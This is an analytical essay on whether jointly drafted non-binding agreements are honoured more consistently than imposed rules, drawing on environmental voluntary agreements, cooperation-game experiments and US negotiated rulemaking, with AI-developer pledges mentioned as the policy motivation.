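# Whether jointly drafted non-binding agreements are implemented more consistently than imposed ones

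## What is compared and how it is measured

A non-binding agreement is a published commitment that creates no legal duty to perform it. Governments often let companies or other governments help write such commitments. The usual argument for this is that people keep promises they helped write, so a jointly drafted text without legal force can work better than a rule that an authority writes alone and imposes. The claim matters for AI policy because much of what governments have obtained since 2023 from the developers of the most capable AI systems consists of pledges that no court will enforce and, in the European Union, a code of practice that developers may sign or decline. If the claim is right, a government that lacks the votes for a statute gives up little by negotiating a pledge instead. Otherwise, the government may get a pledge that developers fully honour without changing anything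 they do.

The claim conflates who wrote the terms with whether they are binding. Jointly drafted and imposed agreements can each be binding or non-binding, which gives four cases.

| | Legally binding | Not legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulated parties write the terms together | A negotiated regulation | The German industry agreement on greenhouse gases |
| Government writes the terms alone | An ordinary emission standard | The EU's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme |

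In a negotiated regulation, a public agency and the parties it regulates draft a rule together, and the rule is as binding as any other. German industry associations negotiated targets for energy use and greenhouse gases with their government in 1995 and 1996, but German constitutional law does not let the government sign such a deal, so nobody could sue over it. An ordinary emission standard applies whether or not firms consent, and a firm that breaks it can be taken to court. Public authorities wrote the requirements of the Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme (EMAS), which has been open to firms since 1993, and firms choose whether to register.

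People who make the claim usually have in mind the German agreement and the emission standard. Those two differ in both authorship and legal force, so either could explain a gap in performance. Isolating the effect of authorship would require comparing the German agreement with EMAS, or a negotiated regulation with an ordinary standard. Even the comparison with EMAS does not fully isolate it. Firms may ignore the scheme, so "imposed" is an odd word for it, and a firm that registers has made a promise even though it wrote none of the text. Choosing to join might make a party more inclined to keep its word, as might helping to write the text.

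### The OECD's three types

Researchers on environmental policy, who have studied these arrangements longest, sort them differently. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers public voluntary programmes, negotiated agreements and unilateral commitments. Börkey and Lévêque (1998) explain in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey written for the OECD, that the types differ in how far public authorities take part.

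In a unilateral commitment, firms write and announce their own targets and compliance provisions. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry began in 1984 after a run of serious accidents and which now has national versions in many countries. In a public voluntary programme, such as EMAS, a public body sets a standard that firms can accept or decline but not negotiate, sometimes offering a subsidy or a logo to those that join. In a negotiated agreement, a public authority and an industry or firm bargain over the terms. Börkey and Lévêque cite an inventory of 312 such agreements in the EU in the mid-1990s, 107 of them Dutch and 93 German.

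This typology classifies agreements by who drafted them and does not cover legal force. Negotiated agreements may be binding or non-binding, and the proportions vary widely between countries. In a sample of seven EU states that Börkey and Lévêque reproduce, 97% of German agreements and all the Italian ones were non-binding, while 90% of the Dutch ones were binding. A study that pools "negotiated agreements" across Europe therefore mixes binding and non-binding agreements, and its average for joint drafting will depend on how many Dutch cases it includes.

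The two questions also can't always be answered with a yes or a no. Dutch agreements, known as covenants, consist of a declaration of intent between the government and an industry association, which has no legal value, and contracts with individual firms, which a civil court can enforce. Authorship can also be partial. In Germany the parties bargained over how ambitious the target should be, whereas in the Netherlands the targets came out of a process that involved parliament, and industry negotiated only the means and the timetable. In Denmark the government wrote the carbon dioxide scheme, but firms could choose whether to join. Those that joined received a rebate on the carbon tax, and if they broke their commitments they had to pay the full tax and repay what they had saved.

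In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a set of policy briefs from a European research network, Barth, Brau and colleagues call the number of non-binding agreements across Europe potentially troublesome. They argue that without legal accountability, one cannot realistically expect industry to keep its promises when conflicts arise. They present this as a prediction that can be tested by observation.

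### Four measures that come apart

Compliance means that a party's actual behaviour conforms to the behaviour the text prescribes. Simmons (1998) takes this definition from the political scientist Oran Young in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of research on why states keep treaties. Implementation means the steps a party takes to put the text into practice, such as passing a law, hiring staff or drawing up a plan, whether or not full compliance follows.

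A state can comply with an agreement while doing little to implement it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted to catch anyway. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect and required little government effort, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet economy collapsed, successor states met many of their environmental obligations because their factories had stopped polluting. Raustiala calls this compliance coincidental. A government can also pass the required laws and set up the responsible office but still miss the target.

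Depth is how far the terms require a party to go beyond what it would have done without them. The idea comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a reply to scholars impressed by how well states keep treaties with hardly any enforcement. Since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from either the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the trend before it, though they concede that both are crude.

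The German agreement shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Industry pledged to cut its specific energy consumption (energy used per unit of output) by 20% between 1990 and 2005. That target looks demanding compared with the situation at signing, but not compared with the earlier trend. Börkey and Lévêque report a calculation by two critics, Jochem and Eichhammer, that energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, while the agreement implied only 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2005. By that calculation, industry could have improved more slowly than before and still complied in full. The agreement may still have required extra effort, since the cheapest savings may already have been made by 1990, but full compliance would be weak evidence that it did.

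Additionality is the change in behaviour that the agreement itself caused. Readers can estimate an agreement's depth from its text on the day of signing, but additionality also depends on what the parties do afterwards. Raustiala calls much the same thing effectiveness, the degree to which a rule induces desired changes in behaviour, but other writers use that word for the state of the underlying problem, such as the level of pollution.

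An agreement can have a higher compliance rate than another and still achieve less. Suppose an industry emits 100 units of a pollutant. Under a negotiated agreement, it promises a 10% cut and delivers all of it, which removes 10 units. Under an imposed rule, it must cut 30% and delivers 60% of that, which removes 18. Compliance is higher under the negotiated agreement, at 100% against 60%, but the imposed rule removes 8 more units. The amount removed is the size of the required cut multiplied by the share delivered, so the imposed rule removes more pollution as long as the industry delivers more than a third of the 30% cut.

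Now suppose emissions would have fallen by 8 units without any policy because firms were replacing old equipment. The negotiated agreement then has an additionality of 2 units and the imposed rule 10. The gap is still 8 units because the same baseline is subtracted from both, but the imposed rule's reduction is now five times the agreement's, up from less than twice. If emissions would have fallen by 10 units anyway, the agreement would have achieved no additional reduction despite full compliance.

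The 60% figure also depends on what is counted. Suppose the 100 units come from ten firms of equal size, each of which must cut 3. A total cut of 18 units could mean that six firms cut 3 and four cut nothing, so 60% of firms comply, or that every firm cuts 1.8 and none complies. Simmons notes a similar difficulty with treaties, where it is unclear what the denominator of a compliance rate should be and parties often write terms loose enough to permit several readings. Measured consistency may therefore depend on who does the counting and how vague the terms are.

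Low compliance can also mislead. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, argues that states often break rules as a negotiating technique, so a violation may be part of how a legal system works rather than a sign that it has failed. In the example above, industry missed its target by 40% under the policy that removed more pollution.

In April 1993, for example, the Dutch chemical industry signed a covenant with several ministries and local authorities that set reduction targets for 1995, 2000 and 2010. According to Börkey and Lévêque, 114 of 125 firms (91%) joined, which measures participation. All 114 drew up a company environmental plan, and the licensing authorities approved 108 of the plans, which measures implementation. Writing in 1998, Börkey and Lévêque could only forecast compliance. Targets for 14 of 62 substances looked hard to reach because suitable technology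 was lacking, though elsewhere they mention only three targets that signatories expected to miss. None of these figures measures additionality, which depends on what would have happened without the covenant. Börkey and Lévêque think that if the industry had refused to negotiate, the government would most likely have imposed the same targets by ordinary regulation.

That answer brings in a second baseline. In its guidance on environmental policy, the OECD tells governments to state a "business-as-usual" scenario before they accept a voluntary target, because firms know their own costs and plans better than officials do and can keep targets at levels they would have reached anyway. The OECD's 2003 volume of case studies, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, found the environmental effectiveness of such approaches "often questionable". Business as usual is the right baseline for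 asking whether an agreement did anything. But the claim about joint drafting compares agreements with imposed rules, so its baseline is what the imposed rule would have achieved. If regulation would have removed 18 units of pollution, a negotiated agreement that removes 10 leaves the air 8 units dirtier than regulation would have, even if firms would have removed none of the 10 without the agreement.

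### Selection, and what a fair test needs

A selection effect is a difference that arises because the parties who sign already differed from those who do not. Suppose again that there are ten firms, five of which have already ordered cleaner furnaces that will cut their emissions by 10%. The government offers a pledge to cut 10%, and those five sign. It then imposes the same cut on the other five, and three of them manage it. Signatories show 100% compliance and the rest 60%, even though signing changed nothing. The rules of the Danish scheme made this problem worse. The government expected only 600 to 800 of the some 200,000 firms liable for the carbon tax to be eligible, chiefly heavy energy users, and by 1996 the 19 that had signed accounted for 20% of industrial energy consumption. Comparing those 19 with everyone else would mostly compare heavy industry with small workshops.

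Parties also select their terms, which is harder to see in the data. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds hardly any difference, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

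Downs and colleagues support this argument with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to equal reductions. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a fixed number of periods. As the reductions get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. With future gains discounted at about 5% a period, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. Countries with weak means of punishment will therefore write shallow treaties and comply with them. The exact numbers do not apply to a firm that makes a pledge to a government, since it is not in a tariff war. But where nobody can punish a breach, we would still expect shallow terms to produce a high rate of compliance, whether or not joint drafting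 helps.

A fair test of the claim compares rules that have the same parties and the same terms but different authors. Using the same parties, or assigning them to each arrangement at random, keeps jointly drafted agreements from looking better only because willing firms joined them. Keeping the terms the same rules out the possibility that one arrangement was implemented more consistently because it was easier to follow. Legal force and monitoring must also match, or the result will partly reflect differences in enforcement. Any remaining difference is the effect of the parties having written the rule.

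One argument for joint drafting is that the parties know their own business and so write better terms. Holding the terms fixed removes this advantage, so the test isolates the effect of a sense of ownership. Judging joint drafting as a whole requires letting the terms vary and comparing results, measured in pollution or whatever else the policy is meant to change, because compliance rates under different terms are not comparable.

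Such tests are rare outside the laboratory. A government normally writes one text for one industry, so a jointly drafted text has no imposed version to compare it with. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), a discussion among international lawyers and political scientists, observes that the world without a given treaty is hard to evaluate and that nobody can study international law experimentally. In a laboratory, a researcher with a few dozen volunteers and a simple rule can at least keep the rule the same and change only who chose it.

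## Experiments on rules chosen by the people they bind

Economists usually run these experiments with a cooperation game, in which each player earns more by holding back but the group earns most if everyone contributes. Some groups vote to adopt a rule that penalises holding back, while the experimenter or a computer imposes the same rule on others.

### Why having a say might matter

Researchers have proposed three reasons why choosing a rule might make people follow it. One is commitment. *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2013) cites work suggesting that people who take part in a decision feel more in control and become more willing to cooperate for its own sake, and that rules imposed from outside can weaken that willingness.

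Another explanation is that a vote acts as a signal. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, argue that when someone votes for a rule, other group members expect that person to follow it, and so become more willing to follow it themselves.

The last is fairness. As Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) note in *Institutions and Behavior*, psychologists have found that people judge an outcome partly by the procedure that led to it, including whether they could state their opinion.

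These explanations predict different results. If commitment explains the effect, people who backed a rule should follow it more closely even when nobody else's behaviour affects them. If the vote matters as a signal of what others support, it should have an effect only where people care what others will do, and people should follow an imposed rule about as closely once they know that the others support it. If fairness matters, people who voted against a rule should also comply better when the vote decided whether it was adopted.

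### A vote that may not count

A selection effect can arise here too, because a group that votes for a rule probably contains more people who wanted to cooperate anyway. To address this, Dal Bó and colleagues let everyone vote and then had a computer randomly decide whether the votes counted.

In the experiment, 276 undergraduates at Brown University played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired every player with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earned in points, with 50 points worth one dollar.

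| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Player defects, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Player defects, fine in force | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

Every player then voted on whether to introduce the fine, which takes 12 points from anyone who defects on a cooperating partner. With the fine, a player facing a cooperator earns 2 points more by cooperating, but a player facing a defector still earns 30 points more by defecting. Someone who cares only about points should therefore cooperate only if they think the chance that their partner will cooperate is above 30 in 32, or about 94%.

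After the vote, the computer decided at random for each group whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke ties. Otherwise the computer itself chose at random whether to introduce the fine. Players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how the others had voted. They then played ten more rounds. This is how many of the players facing a fine cooperated in the first of those rounds:

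| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The gap in the bottom row is partly a selection effect, because 76% of players in groups that chose the fine had voted for it, against 52% in groups where the computer imposed it. The upper rows remove this problem by comparing people who voted the same way. Players voted before the computer decided whether to count the votes, so the yes-voters in both columns are the same kind of people. They cooperated 24 percentage points more often when the group's vote had introduced the fine than when the computer had. Among players who had voted against the fine, it made no difference who had introduced it.

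Dal Bó and colleagues use these figures to break down the effect of adopting the fine by vote. Cooperation was 72% in groups that voted the fine in and 17.5% in groups that voted it down, a gap of about 55 points. They attribute 4 of those points to selection, since groups that voted the fine in had more yes-voters, who cooperated somewhat more even without it. They attribute another 36 points to the fine itself, based on its effect when a computer imposes it, and the remaining 14 to the group having chosen the rule.

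Among yes-voters, the estimated effect stayed between 20 and 32 points through all ten rounds, although the estimates are imprecise. No-voters also began to cooperate more in groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting yes-voters, but that gain had mostly disappeared by the last few rounds.

In 2009 the researchers tested the signal explanation in ten more sessions with 148 students. The computer nearly always ignored the votes but told players whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, yes-voters who knew that at least two members wanted it cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below the 82% in groups that had chosen it. On these figures, information about the others' votes explains only about a fifth of the effect. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a joint decision may instead create a norm of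 cooperating, or help players settle on the better of the two outcomes that the fine makes stable.

Some of their other results are weaker. Groups that split two against two offer the cleanest comparison, because chance alone decided whether they got the fine and whether their votes counted. Over the ten rounds, tied groups cooperated 52% of the time under a chosen fine and 43.5% under an imposed one, but with only six groups under the chosen fine and five under the imposed one, the gap could easily be due to chance. The effect among yes-voters also came entirely from those with lower scores in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. They cooperated 86% of the time under a chosen fine and 38% under an imposed one, while high scorers cooperated about 77% of the time under both. Dal Bó and colleagues count this as further evidence against the signal explanation,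 since they would expect better reasoners to infer more from a vote's result. With so few people in each category, this only tentatively suggests that people who calculate their interests carefully care less who chose the rule. If so, the result may apply less well to companies with legal departments.

The later paper *The Democracy Effect* uses a different statistical method to remove selection and confirms the effect in the 2010 data. It also reports a second experiment in which people worked at a real task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Choosing the policy made no difference there. Commitment alone should have produced an effect there too, so the result suggests that a vote works mainly by changing what group members expect of each other. Choosing a rule together might do this even when players learn little about who voted for what.

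### Fines too small to deter

The fine in the Brown experiment was just large enough to make cooperation profitable for players who trusted their partners. Non-binding agreements carry no penalty, so the closest laboratory match is Tyran and Feld's experiment, which included a fine too small to deter anyone who cared only about money.

In the experiment, 102 students at the University of St. Gallen played a game once, anonymously, in groups of three. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot, and every point in the pot gave half a point to each of the three members. Contributing a point earned the group 1.5 points but left the contributor half a point worse off, so a player who gave all 20 lost 10. The rule required everyone to give all 20. Players who gave less were fined 4 points in the mild version and 14 in the severe one. A selfish player would break the mild rule,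 because the fine was smaller than the 10 points lost by contributing, but would obey the severe one. The researchers imposed the rules on 42 of the students and let the other 60 adopt or reject them by majority vote.

With no rule, students contributed 30% of their points on average. The table shows what they contributed in the other conditions.

| | Mild fine | Severe fine |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter imposes the rule | 38% | 93% |
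| Group votes for the rule | 64% | 96% |
| Group votes the rule down | 22% | 15% |

Imposing the mild fine raised contributions only from 30% to 38%, a difference well within chance. When a group voted for the same fine, contributions rose to 64%, and the share of students who complied in full rose from 36% to 58%. Tyran and Feld (2006) draw the same conclusion in the published version of the study, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*.

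The severe fine worked almost perfectly whether or not the group had chosen it, so choosing the rule made a difference only when the penalty was weak. That is encouraging for non-binding agreements, whose penalties are the weakest possible. But governments often have to choose between a negotiated pledge and a real regulation, and the matching comparison here is between the mild rule that groups chose and the severe rule that the experimenter imposed. The imposed rule did better, at 93% compared with 64%. The researchers point out that severe rules may cost far more to enforce outside the laboratory, where a computer cannot deduct the fine.

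The results of the two experiments differ for people who opposed the rule. At St. Gallen, students who had voted against the mild fine contributed 68% once the group adopted it, slightly more than the 62% from those who had voted for it. When the group rejected the fine, the figures were 23% and 17%, respectively. The researchers conclude that selection does not drive their result. At Brown, it at first made no difference to no-voters whether the group had chosen the fine.

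The difference may come from how clearly the vote signaled what others would give. Tyran and Feld asked each student to choose a contribution for every possible outcome of the vote and to forecast what the others would give. Students expected the other two members to give about 25% of their points if both had voted against the rule and about 95% if both had voted for it, and they tended to give more when they expected more from the others. The Brown students had much weaker evidence than a yes vote from both other members, because they knew only that their group had adopted the fine or, in the later sessions, roughly how many members wanted it.

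Tyran and Feld say that a signal can also discourage people. Contributions were lower in groups that had rejected a rule than in groups that had never voted on one, though the difference was not statistically significant. If firms behave similarly, failed negotiations with a government may lower each firm's opinion of the others' intentions.

### Choosing how to enforce

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, let groups choose a means of enforcement instead of a rule about how much to give. At the University of Innsbruck, 440 students played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, a student had 20 units to keep or put into a common pot, which paid each member 0.4 units for every unit in it. Some groups played only this game, while in others members could also spend a unit to take one unit from another member, or to give one. In a strong version,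 each unit spent took away or gave three. The experimenters assigned each of 50 groups one of these arrangements, and the other 60 groups chose their own. Members who wanted a vote paid 10 units for it, and the voters had to agree unanimously.

Members contributed an average of 8.8 units a round when the experimenters imposed the weak punishment option and 16.1 when their group chose it. They contributed 12.1 units when the experimenters imposed the strong punishment option, still less than under the weak option that groups chose. The gains from choosing were smaller for rewards, from 6.6 to 8.5 units in the weak version and from 11.2 to 14.6 in the strong one, and only borderline significant.

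The figure of 16.1 is uncertain because only five of the 40 groups offered the weak punishment option ended up with it, and one of those got it by a random draw after none of its members voted. None of the 20 groups offered strong punishment chose it. The experiment did not have a computer override any votes, so the researchers could not separate the effect of choosing from the fact that some groups wanted to punish. They point out that contributions did not depend on how many members of a group had voted, and conclude that the choice itself raises cooperation. But the four groups that made the effort to vote for a punishment option may have been unusual. The journal version, *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2010), reports the same positive effect of choosing.

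A less prominent result bears more directly on non-binding agreements. Many groups chose the plain game, which has no means of enforcement, and Sutter and colleagues found that these groups contributed no more than groups that had been assigned it. The researchers think this is unsurprising, because the plain game gives members no way to show approval or disapproval of what others do. The groups differ from firms that sign a pledge, because they chose their own arrangement but had not promised each other anything.

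In an experiment by Kroll and co-authors, groups voted on a non-binding minimum contribution. Contributions rose significantly when members could punish those who fell short. Sutter and colleagues, who describe the experiment, attribute the improvement to the possibility of punishment and not to the vote.

### Agreements that people write themselves

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the rules, and the players could only accept or reject them. Joint drafting is closer to people working out their own terms by talking. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied this with common-pool resources such as fisheries and grazing land, where whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. They begin by observing that many real communities keep commitments about such resources without any outside authority.

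In an article subtitled "Self-Governance Is Possible", Ostrom and colleagues compared three arrangements in laboratory experiments. In the first, participants could talk to each other, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. In the second, they could penalise each other repeatedly but could not make an agreement. In the third, they talked once and then had repeated chances to penalise each other. The experiments test whether an agreement that no outsider enforces can change behaviour at all. They do not isolate the effect of people writing their own rules, because no group had the same terms imposed on it from outside.

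*The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons* lists studies, going back to the 1980s, in which talking improved cooperation even though nothing participants said was binding. Tyran and Feld think this works because people use the discussion to commit themselves to contributing. These studies are good evidence that non-binding agreements can change behavior, at least among a few people in a room. They are weaker evidence that drafting the terms jointly helps, because a discussion also lets people explain the problem to each other and get acquainted, and either could raise cooperation even if someone else then wrote the terms.

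### Where the imposed rule did better

Most of these studies used students at American and European universities. Vollan and colleagues repeated the mild-fine experiment in China with students at a leading university in Beijing and 150 migrant workers from rural areas. Players had 10 points each. Giving all 10 reduced a player's own earnings by 5 points, while the fine for giving fewer was 2. Each participant played without the rule, with an imposed rule and with a vote on the rule, in varying order.

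Both groups of participants contributed most under the imposed rule. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison exaggerates the case against voting because some groups voted the rule down and then played without it. Even so, they report an overall advantage for imposed rules, with some positive effects of voting among the students.

The researchers also asked participants about their values. The advantage of imposed rules came from people who strongly valued obeying authority. They contributed more under the rule whether or not they agreed with it. Participants who valued obedience less cooperated more when the group had adopted the rule by vote, much like participants in Western experiments. Vollan and colleagues mention a similar result by Iyengar and Lepper, who found that Anglo-American children in San Francisco worked hardest at puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American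 children worked hardest at puzzles their mothers had picked.

These findings fit the fairness explanation best. Having a say seems to help when people think decisions should be made that way, and to help less when they accept that someone else is entitled to decide. An industry that regards its regulator as legitimate may therefore comply with an imposed rule about as well as with a negotiated one.

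Overall, the experiments still lean towards an effect of choosing the rules. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó describes work in which democracy affects behaviour itself, as well as which policies people adopt. Vollan and colleagues list about ten economic experiments with the same result, and a combined analysis of 19 psychological studies that found a positive effect of democratic leadership on satisfaction and cooperation. But experimenters have tested the effect mostly in small groups whose members depend on each other, and the null result in *The Democracy Effect* suggests that it may not extend much beyond such groups.

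### Reasons for an assigned goal

Psychologists who study motivation at work had a similar dispute about goals. Miriam Erez had found that people performed better when they helped set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that assigned goals worked just as well. In 1988 the two published experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. Much of their disagreement came from how they had assigned the goals. Erez had told people only what to achieve, while Latham had also given them a reason. When an assigned goal came with an explanation, people did about as well as when they had helped set it.

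This matters for the cooperation games, because nobody there explained the imposed rule. At Brown, players voted, then saw a message that their votes had been ignored, and a computer imposed the rule at random. Some of the gap between chosen and imposed fines may therefore reflect annoyance at having their votes ignored. Governments usually publish their reasons for a rule and often consult the firms concerned before deciding. A negotiated agreement should therefore be compared with a regulation that the government has explained, and the advantage of joint authorship is then probably smaller than the laboratory figures suggest.

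### From students to firms

The biggest difference between the games and a government's agreement with an industry is who benefits. In the games, a student who votes for a fine expects to earn more because the other members will contribute. When chemical firms promise to cut their emissions, most of the benefit goes to people living nearby, who are not in the group. Firms may still care what their rivals do, since a firm that spends money on cleaner equipment can lose customers to one that doesn't. A joint agreement might then reassure each firm that the others will bear the same cost, and the signal explanation would apply. But firms also share an interest in a weak agreement that ignores the people outside the group, and the games had no such outsiders.

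The experimenters also fixed the terms. Students could accept or reject a fine but could not bargain it down from 12 points to 3, or replace "give all 20 points" with "make reasonable efforts to contribute". An industry that helps to write its terms can do both, so the games test the effect of having a say in a rule but not the effect of joint drafting as a whole.

Enforcement in the laboratory was automatic or nearly so, because the researchers knew when a student gave less than the rule required and deducted the fine. The mild fine at St. Gallen, the closest match to a non-binding agreement, took a fifth of the starting points from every player who broke the rule. A signatory who breaks a non-binding pledge faces no penalty, and often nobody checks. The vote at St. Gallen may have worked because it came on top of a small but certain penalty, and the experiment did not have groups vote on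 a rule without one.

The participants were also individuals who followed the rule minutes after voting on it. Sessions at Brown lasted little more than half an hour, and students earned about $25 on average. A company's commitment has to last for years, and the staff who negotiated it may not carry it out, so it is not obvious whose sense of ownership would matter. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results may be useful for villages, workplaces and small groups such as university departments, but are unsure how far they apply to whole states.

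Finally, in the games the majority's choice bound everyone. Students who had voted against a fine still paid it if they broke the rule, and at Innsbruck members who had not voted still had to play under the arrangement the others chose. But a firm that dislikes a voluntary agreement can stay out of it. If firms are conditional cooperators, as many of the students were, those that sign may do less when others stay out. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, students who imagined that neither of the others had supported the rule expected them to contribute only about a quarter of what it required.

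## Negotiated regulations and loan programmes

Outside the laboratory, the regulations that US federal agencies negotiate with industry and other groups come close to a fair test of joint drafting, because authorship varies while legal force stays the same. The drafters are also organisations, including companies, trade associations, state governments and campaign groups, and each sends a representative who has to answer to it.

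### How the parties write a rule

An agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, collects written comments and issues a final version, which affected parties can challenge in court. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, notes in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2017) that companies and campaigners may see little point in engaging with a proposal and may file comments only to keep the option of suing. In 1982 Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer, argued that agencies should bring these parties together before drafting a rule. Congress endorsed the idea in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

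Under the Act, the agency announces that it intends to negotiate and sets up a committee of its own staff and representatives of the affected interests. The committee meets in public and tries to reach consensus on a text, which requires unanimity unless the members unanimously agree to a lower threshold. The agency then normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and takes comments as usual. The agency alone issues the final rule and can still change the text before doing so. Courts give a negotiated rule no special deference.

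Harter also wanted the agency to have a negotiator at the table. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), a tribute in the *Administrative Law Review*, one reason was that this person could tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. Companies in such talks usually expect a binding rule whether or not they reach agreement, while those negotiating a voluntary pledge may expect nothing to happen if the talks fail, so they have less reason to compromise.

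As Freeman and Langbein (2000) explain in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, advocates expected that sharing responsibility for a rule would make the parties see it as theirs and find it more acceptable. The parties would then be more likely to comply and less inclined to sue.

### Time and lawsuits

Researchers first tested whether negotiation saved time and prevented lawsuits, which are easier to measure than compliance. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) found that federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, out of roughly 47,600 final rules since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued 12 of the 35, more than any other agency, so he concentrated on those.

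The 12 negotiated EPA rules took an average of 1,013 days, counting from the announcement that the agency would negotiate. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had measured an average of 1,108 days for the agency's more substantial rules, but they counted from an earlier point, when a rule entered the agency's internal management system. For four negotiated rules that both methods covered, the earlier start added more than four months, so the apparent saving of about three months may not be real.

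Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. After correcting these errors, he calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32%. With so few rules, a decision about one case can change the result substantially. The EPA's rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and one party had walked out of the talks. Leaving it out of Coglianese's list lowers the average to 876 days, about a fifth below the figure for ordinary rules. But excluding failed talks makes negotiation look faster than an agency should expect when it starts, since it cannot know which talks will fail.

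The dispute over lawsuits began with the claim, repeated for years by officials and scholars, that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Using court records, he calculated that parties had challenged about 26% of the rules the EPA issued from 1987 to 1991. For significant rules under two major statutes, the figure was 35%. Parties had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%.

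This is weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits. If every negotiated rule had a 35% chance of a challenge, six or more of the 12 would face one about a fifth of the time. The same result is much stronger evidence against a government review's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

Agency managers also choose which rules to negotiate, which creates a selection effect. Coglianese argues that this effect favours negotiation, because the standard advice is to negotiate only where agreement looks likely. He found two rules for which the EPA rejected or abandoned negotiation and then used the ordinary procedure, and parties took both to court. If he is right, negotiation did no better than the ordinary procedure even though it was used for easier cases.

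### Authors who sued over their own rule

The lawsuits are better evidence about ownership when the party suing helped write the rule. Harter pointed out that none of the negotiated rules that ended up in court matched the text the participants had agreed on. In his view, the parties were objecting to what the agency had changed or added. Coglianese disagreed, citing cases in which outsiders challenged provisions that the participants had accepted. One case involved a rule on wood furniture coatings. The committee had agreed to list certain chemicals as of potential concern, and three trade associations with no seat on the committee sued over the list.

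That case provides little evidence on whether authors stand by their own text. But in the other five, at least one party that sued had taken part in the talks or had a representative there. Harter's explanation fits some of these. The American Water Works Association, for example, sat on the committee for a rule on collecting drinking-water data, then sued over a monitoring procedure that it said had not been in the proposal. It withdrew the case after several months of discussions with the agency.

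It fits the rule on asbestos in schools less well. The Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry association, signed a statement of limited consensus at the end of the talks but then sued because the rule did not define a safe level of exposure. The court upheld the rule. Chemical companies that had negotiated a rule on leaking equipment also challenged parts of it later, though most of their objections concerned sections the EPA had added. One change they obtained dealt with compressors, which the industry had overlooked in the talks. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time.

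The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, took part in negotiating a rule on cleaner gasoline. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the institute and the oil company Texaco had both sued, objecting to a plan to publish data on individual refiners. Two more oil companies, Fina and Amerada Hess, also sued, although in theory the institute and other oil companies had represented them in the talks. Fina objected to the baseline the EPA had assigned to it, and Amerada Hess to limits on the composition of fuel. Both concerns were specific enough that an industry-wide negotiator could easily have missed them or traded them away. Any sense of ownership the institute's negotiators felt did not stop the institute or the companies it represented from suing.

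Lawsuits are still a poor measure of compliance. A company can sue over a rule while obeying it, or break the rule and never sue. Some organisations file only because the deadline for a challenge is short (45 days under the drinking-water law) and they want to preserve the right to sue while they talk to the agency. Coglianese mentions compliance as another possible benefit of negotiation that may be difficult to measure, but his study covers only time and lawsuits.

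### What the participants thought

In the first phase of their study, Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein telephoned just over 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. Their average overall rating was 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and about two thirds thought their influence on the outcome had been moderate or major. They also generally expected the rules to survive in court and work in practice.

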